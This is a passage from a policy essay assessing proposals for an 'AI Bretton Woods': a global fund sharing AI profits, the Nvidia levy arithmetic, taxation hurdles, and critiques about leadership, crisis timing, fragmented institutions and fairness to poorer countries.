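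A global sovereign wealth fund would hold and invest the money on behalf of everyone. It would make regular payments to individuals, starting in the poorest communities and reaching more people as the fund grew. Yelizarova wants each person to have a legal right to a share, so that the payments would not depend on charity.

She points to two existing funds. Alaska usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year from its oil revenue, but the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their right to it. Both funds show that a government can pay a dividend reliably for years. But both governments control the source of the income, while a global fund would start with no revenue source of its own and no power to tax.

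Yelizarova does not settle who would run the fund. A conference could help decide this, and the voting rule would matter a great deal. If votes followed contributions, as they largely do at the IMF, the countries with the AI companies would decide what everyone else received. If votes followed population, India and China would have the most say over money that came largely from the United States. Yelizarova mentions the 1944 conference only as an example of a crisis leading to new institutions, and she advises having a plan ready before the next crisis.

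### What a tenth of Nvidia's profits would pay

The chipmaker Nvidia reported $65.3 billion of net income for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At that rate, it would earn about $261 billion a year. If it gave a tenth of that to a global fund, the fund would receive about $26 billion a year, or about $3 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people.

| Money paid out each year | Shared among 8.2 billion people | Shared among the poorest 700 million |
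|---|---|---|
| $26 billion (a tenth of Nvidia's profits now) | $3 each | $37 each |
| $261 billion (a tenth of profits ten times larger) | $32 each | $373 each |

None of these payments could replace a wage in a rich country. But $373 is about a dollar a day, which would raise the income of someone living on two or three dollars a day by a third to a half. Yelizarova's plan to start with the poorest therefore makes sense at any level of profit that companies have reached so far. Other AI companies could add to the fund, but giving everyone a living income would take a great many companies as profitable as Nvidia.

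Nvidia could afford the $26 billion. It returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in that one quarter.

The windfall clause would collect much less from Nvidia at present. If the world produces about $120 trillion a year, Nvidia would owe 1 per cent of its profits above $120 billion. That comes to $1.4 billion, or 17 cents a person. If its profits grew tenfold and the world economy stayed the same size, it would owe about $293 billion, slightly more than under the flat tenth. The clause is insurance against an extreme future and would do very little for workers who lost their jobs before then.

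### Why the money is hard to collect

Companies and governments would first have to agree on what counts as profit. For the quarter that ended in July, NVIDIA reported net income of $59.7 billion under standard accounting rules and $54.0 billion under its own adjusted measure. A contract would need to specify one measure, and a company with good accountants could then work to reduce the figure it reports. It also matters which companies pay, because a levy on AI laboratories would raise nothing while they were losing money, even if their chip suppliers were making large profits.

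Only governments can force a company to pay, and the US government has the most power over Nvidia. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so if Congress taxed Nvidia and shared the money equally among everyone in the world, about 96 cents of every dollar would go abroad.

Other governments could tax the company's sales in their own countries, but they would risk a dispute with Washington. In The Science of Where Magazine's *Towards the Digital Stability Board for a digital Bretton Woods*, Fay described how the United States withdrew from talks on taxing digital companies. Trade tensions grew with Canada, France and Britain, which had proposed their own taxes.

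Governments will also find it hard to replace the income tax they lose when workers lose their jobs. Barhoumi and colleagues expect higher corporate taxes to replace only some of the lost revenue, partly because of tax competition. They think the problem will be worst in countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad, which would also have the strongest claim to a global dividend.

Owning shares would avoid some of this, since a shareholder has a legal claim on a company's future value. But a global fund would have to get the shares before they became too expensive, and someone would have to give them up or pay for them. The fund's AI shares would also lose value in the crash Georgieva fears, perhaps just when people most needed the money.

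In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning doubt that governments can wait for AI profits to arrive and then tax and redistribute them. By then, they argue, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid the tax and everyone else too weak to insist on it. They would rather give people useful assets early. Their proposals include international funds to pay for computing power, electricity and internet access in poorer regions.

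Jointly financing power stations and networks is closer to the World Bank's original work than to a dividend. It also has a practical advantage, because governments already know how to do it and could begin before anyone had earned a windfall.

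## Objections to the analogy, and the replies

Nobody seems to have published a full critique of an AI Bretton Woods, probably because the proposals are few and short. The objections come from two related debates, about how to govern AI and about whether the world economy needs a new Bretton Woods. Critics of a new Bretton Woods were mostly concerned with trade, debt and climate change, so not all of their arguments apply to AI.

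### Nobody to sponsor it

In 1944 the United States held most of the world's gold and was willing to put some of it into a common fund. In *An Era of Possibility*, a lecture at IMF headquarters, Shanmugaratnam (2025) argued that the United States contributed heavily to keeping the post-war system running and got more back through its economy, its financial markets and its influence abroad. But he saw "little prospect of a return to that world", in which one power was by far the strongest and took such a broad view of its own interests.

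He was speaking about the world order and turned to AI safety only at the end. He fears a repeat of the years after the First World War, when no country led the world economy. He still supports cooperation, and wants coalitions of willing countries to make agreements that others can join later.

In *Reform or Realignment?*, Hamilton (2025) also writes about calls for a new Bretton Woods in general and supports reform. He points out that the core members of the 1944 system shared the goal of full employment and a broadly similar idea of government. Many of the countries that would have to cooperate today do not share values, and technology is changing the demand for labour so much that a promise of full employment would no longer be enough. He doubts that reform will come in "any single moment" and expects like-minded countries to form clubs, which would then make wider agreements on a few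 common problems. Both the United States and China would have to anchor the system.

The leadership objection combines two claims, that no country is dominant enough to lead and that no dominant country is willing to. For AI, the first claim is doubtful. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. China has about 15 per cent. The American share is larger than the United States' share of the world's gold reserves in 1944. The United States is unwilling to lead, but a government can change its position faster than its rivals can build supercomputers.

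The best reply is that a conference could have two sponsors, since Britain and the United States each wrote a plan for the 1944 conference. But unlike Britain, China is a competitor of the United States rather than an ally, and it does not need American money.

American and Chinese officials did talk about AI in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice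 of America noted that no written statement after the talks mentioned this.

These contacts weaken the claim that the two governments cannot cooperate on AI. They give little evidence of whether the two could reach an economic settlement, because officials have described discussions of accidents and weapons, not profits, tax or jobs.

Meanwhile, each country has been gathering its own partners. China has the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in July. The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after its June summit. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. All 193 UN members met in Geneva in July for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the United States took part only at working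 level, and the dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session.

So far this looks more like Hamilton's clubs than the 1944 conference. A written agreement between Washington and Beijing that required concessions from both, for instance on taxing AI companies or sharing computing power, would be good evidence that Hamilton and Shanmugaratnam are too pessimistic.

### Waiting for a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper, argues that better summits will not produce binding rules. The United States has no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspectors who would see its confidential models. Rapid progress may have to wait until the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore, for example after AI causes a financial collapse or people lose control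 of an AI system.

They do not think any disaster will do. They compare three:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** froze credit in all the major economies at once. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed tougher capital rules for banks.
- **The WannaCry attack of 2017** infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but governments agreed little internationally because no institution had the job of dealing with such an attack.
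- **The COVID-19 pandemic** caused somewhere between 19 and 36 million excess deaths. Governments argued about its origin, competed for vaccines and mostly went their own way.

A crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when it hurts all the major powers about equally, its cause is clear, governments trust the experts, and suitable institutions already exist. The pandemic met few of these conditions. Medhora and Owen called for a digital Bretton Woods in April 2020, believing the pandemic had created an opportunity for one, but none followed.

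People who want a conference can reply that preparation need not wait for the opening. White started on his plan in December 1941, and the delegates met before the war ended. Wilkinson and colleagues largely agree, and recommend that governments draft "off-the-shelf" treaties now. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used as refrigerants, was ready years before governments adopted the amendment.

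None of the calls for an AI Bretton Woods includes a draft as detailed as White's or Keynes's. A comparable draft of an AI treaty would fix its scope and main obligations in advance. It would be divided into separate parts, so that governments could use the ones that suited the crisis, and would rely on existing means of enforcement where possible.

However, Bretton Woods is only a partial precedent. Its planners had lived through the Depression and were in the middle of a world war. Their work shows that officials can write the rules before a crisis ends, but not that governments will sign them without a crisis.

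The type of crisis also matters. The crash that Georgieva fears would hurt most major economies at the same time, central bankers would understand it, and the IMF and Financial Stability Board already exist. It could well lead to an agreement, but probably one on financial regulation. Mass unemployment would fail most of the tests, because it would arrive more slowly and unevenly, economists would argue about how much of it AI had caused, and it would hurt countries without AI companies most.

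People who want to share AI's profits therefore cannot count on a crisis to help them, which is another reason to seek commitments early.

A United Nations request will test whether governments can act without a disaster to prompt them. On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for these modest steps. If governments still cannot agree by late 2027, it will be hard to believe they would agree on something as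 expensive as an economic settlement.

### One settlement or many bodies

Other critics think a founding conference is unnecessary. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will end up with a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. Climate change already has one, which includes a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the development banks and smaller groups of governments.

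The paper gives three reasons why separate institutions would suit AI. Governments have to make progress on science, access and military use at the same time, and one institution would struggle to handle them all. They can choose different members for different problems, so a quarrel over weapons need not stop work on medical AI. And they can begin with voluntary agreements instead of waiting for treaties, which take years to negotiate and ratify. The paper also admits that separate bodies leave gaps, duplicate each other's work, and allow a government that dislikes one body to turn to another.

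*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), a Brookings commentary, compares AI governance to the internet, where traffic takes another route if one connection fails. Its main example is the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, the OECD worked out how companies would report on it, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group of supporters.

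The process moved quickly by diplomatic standards. But nothing obliged the G7 leaders to keep it going, and as Tanner and colleagues point out, the texts from the leaders' June 2026 meeting in France did not mention it.

Kahler (2024), writing about the world economy rather than AI in *The Bretton Woods Moment—and Its Necessary Replacement*, thinks calls for a conference in the style of 1944 "will fail" because the conditions that made it possible have gone. In 1944 the United States had overwhelming influence, economies were mostly closed and developing countries had little part in the decisions. He still values the IMF and World Bank, which can give legitimacy to other actors' efforts and keep those efforts roughly aligned. But he expects any successful reform to be "incremental and partial".

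In Kahler's account, the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, long dominated the rules for taxing multinational companies. In November 2023 a large group of developing countries called for a convention on tax that would bring the issue back to the United Nations. The case for worldwide AI rules is strongest on tax, but governments can already negotiate it at the OECD and the UN. Anyone who wants an AI conference to deal with tax needs to explain why it would do better than either.

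Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, proposes copying a particular institution, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Wagman chaired its risk group, so she knows the model well and has reason to like it. Under her version for AI:

1. Governments agree on broad norms for risks that nearly everyone recognises.
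2. They turn the norms into criteria that measure results, because detailed technical rules would soon be out of date.
3. Independent panels, with members from governments and companies, judge whether countries and companies meet the criteria.
4. Those that comply get trust and access to markets, and those that do not face rising costs.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty behind it, yet governments take it seriously. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the FATF publishes lists of countries with weak rules, and private banks then do less business there. The G7 started the FATF in 1989, and the IMF and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards.

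This would be harder with AI. A small country on a FATF list suffers because it needs foreign banks more than they need it. The most advanced AI companies are in the United States and China, and a bad rating would hardly persuade investors to leave either. Wagman herself says an understanding between the two countries would be essential, which brings back the problem of leadership. Her system might work better on smaller countries that tried to attract AI companies with weak rules.

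The main reply to all these proposals is that networks set standards but raise and share very little money. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a fund, run by the UN Secretariat, to help poorer countries build AI capacity. Kerry and colleagues report that the General Assembly did not support it and called for partnerships instead. The United States promised $100 million for similar purposes, an amount Nvidia earns in less than four hours at its latest rate of profit. Of that sum, $30 million was foreign aid, and the rest came from AI companies as funding or credits.

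These figures are a weaker argument for a conference than they appear. The General Assembly, the most inclusive forum there is, turned down the fund. Money can also be raised without a founding conference. The World Bank, two UN agencies and the Gates Foundation set up Gavi in 2000 to make vaccines affordable in poor countries, and the Global Fund, founded two years later, pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Carnegie paper suggests a similar partnership for AI.

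Such partnerships depend on donors who can stop giving, whereas IMF members had to pay their quotas. The reply therefore holds only for guaranteed money. If an AI fund on Gavi's model raised several billion dollars a year, there would be much less need for a conference.

### Who would write the rules

Görgen is worried about where new institutions come from. He is criticizing the economists' "We Must Act Now" statement, but his argument also applies to an AI Bretton Woods. He warns that if the institutions come only from "Washington and its allied forums", they will manage the change for their members and leave everyone else to deal with the consequences. Poorer countries would supply data, energy, minerals and customers while the profits went elsewhere, and would then receive the bill, "issued in dollars and written in English".

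The original Bretton Woods partly supports his view. Countries' votes depended on their contributions, which left the smallest countries with very few. Wilkinson and colleagues say that poorer countries hurt by the 2008 financial crisis also had little influence on the rules that followed.

Small states have since said what they want from AI. Barbados and the United Nations jointly hosted the summit in Bridgetown where Guterres made his appeal. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that year's UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

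Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua reports that participants wanted governments, companies and charities to give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of specialised chips. They also wanted stronger institutions to deal with AI's risks, especially in poorer countries. The summit's closing statement urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in those countries' AI capacity. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's government likewise concluded from the meeting that countries should share AI's benefits more evenly.

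These are requests for equipment, investment and expertise more than for votes or a share of profits. They fit what governments told the UN before the Geneva dialogue, when, as Tanner and colleagues note, governments put building capacity first and most other groups consulted put safety first. A conference that dealt mainly with the dangers of advanced AI would leave out much of what smaller countries are asking for.

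Supporters of a conference have a good answer to Görgen, since the alternatives are usually less fair. Latin American delegates at least attended Bretton Woods and could push for development lending. A club such as the G7 writes its rules before inviting others to join. The Carnegie Endowment itself warns that an AI version of the FATF could look like another attempt by privileged countries to impose their standards on poorer ones. So Görgen's objection counts against Wagman's proposal at least as much as against a conference.

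Moving the headquarters would not solve the problem either. An organisation in Shanghai could depend on China as heavily as the IMF has depended on the United States. Its fairness would depend on how members vote and who pays.

Countries' voting power in a new fund is hard to separate from their contributions to it. If the countries with the AI companies controlled the fund, Görgen's warning would come true, but if they had no more say than other countries, they might not contribute. One compromise would be to require two majorities for every important decision, one of countries and one weighted by contributions. Shanmugaratnam mentions double majorities as an option for the World Trade Organization, whose members now need consensus. It is unknown whether this would satisfy both sides, and the first large AI fund to try it would provide better evidence than the 1944 conference does.

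### Where the two sides part

The disagreement over the number of institutions is minor. Fay and Medhora's board and Yu's council would both work with existing bodies, and Kahler wants the old institutions to coordinate the new ones.

The larger disagreement is about whether cooperation that starts small will eventually include sharing money. Hamilton expects successful clubs to attract new members and take on harder problems. This is plausible for technical standards, which become more useful as more countries adopt them. But each poor country that joins a fund adds another claim on the same money, so the members who pay have a reason to limit membership. The world can do without a conference if Hamilton is right about money as well as standards, but otherwise somebody will have to negotiate the sharing directly.

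Wagman also disagrees with Wilkinson and colleagues about when governments will accept limits on their own actions. Wagman says that waiting to govern AI until after a catastrophe would be "surrender", while Wilkinson and colleagues think governments may refuse to do much before one. Both would start drafting now. But officials who expect to sign soon have to write something that Washington and Beijing can accept today, while those who expect to wait can write something more ambitious and save it for later.
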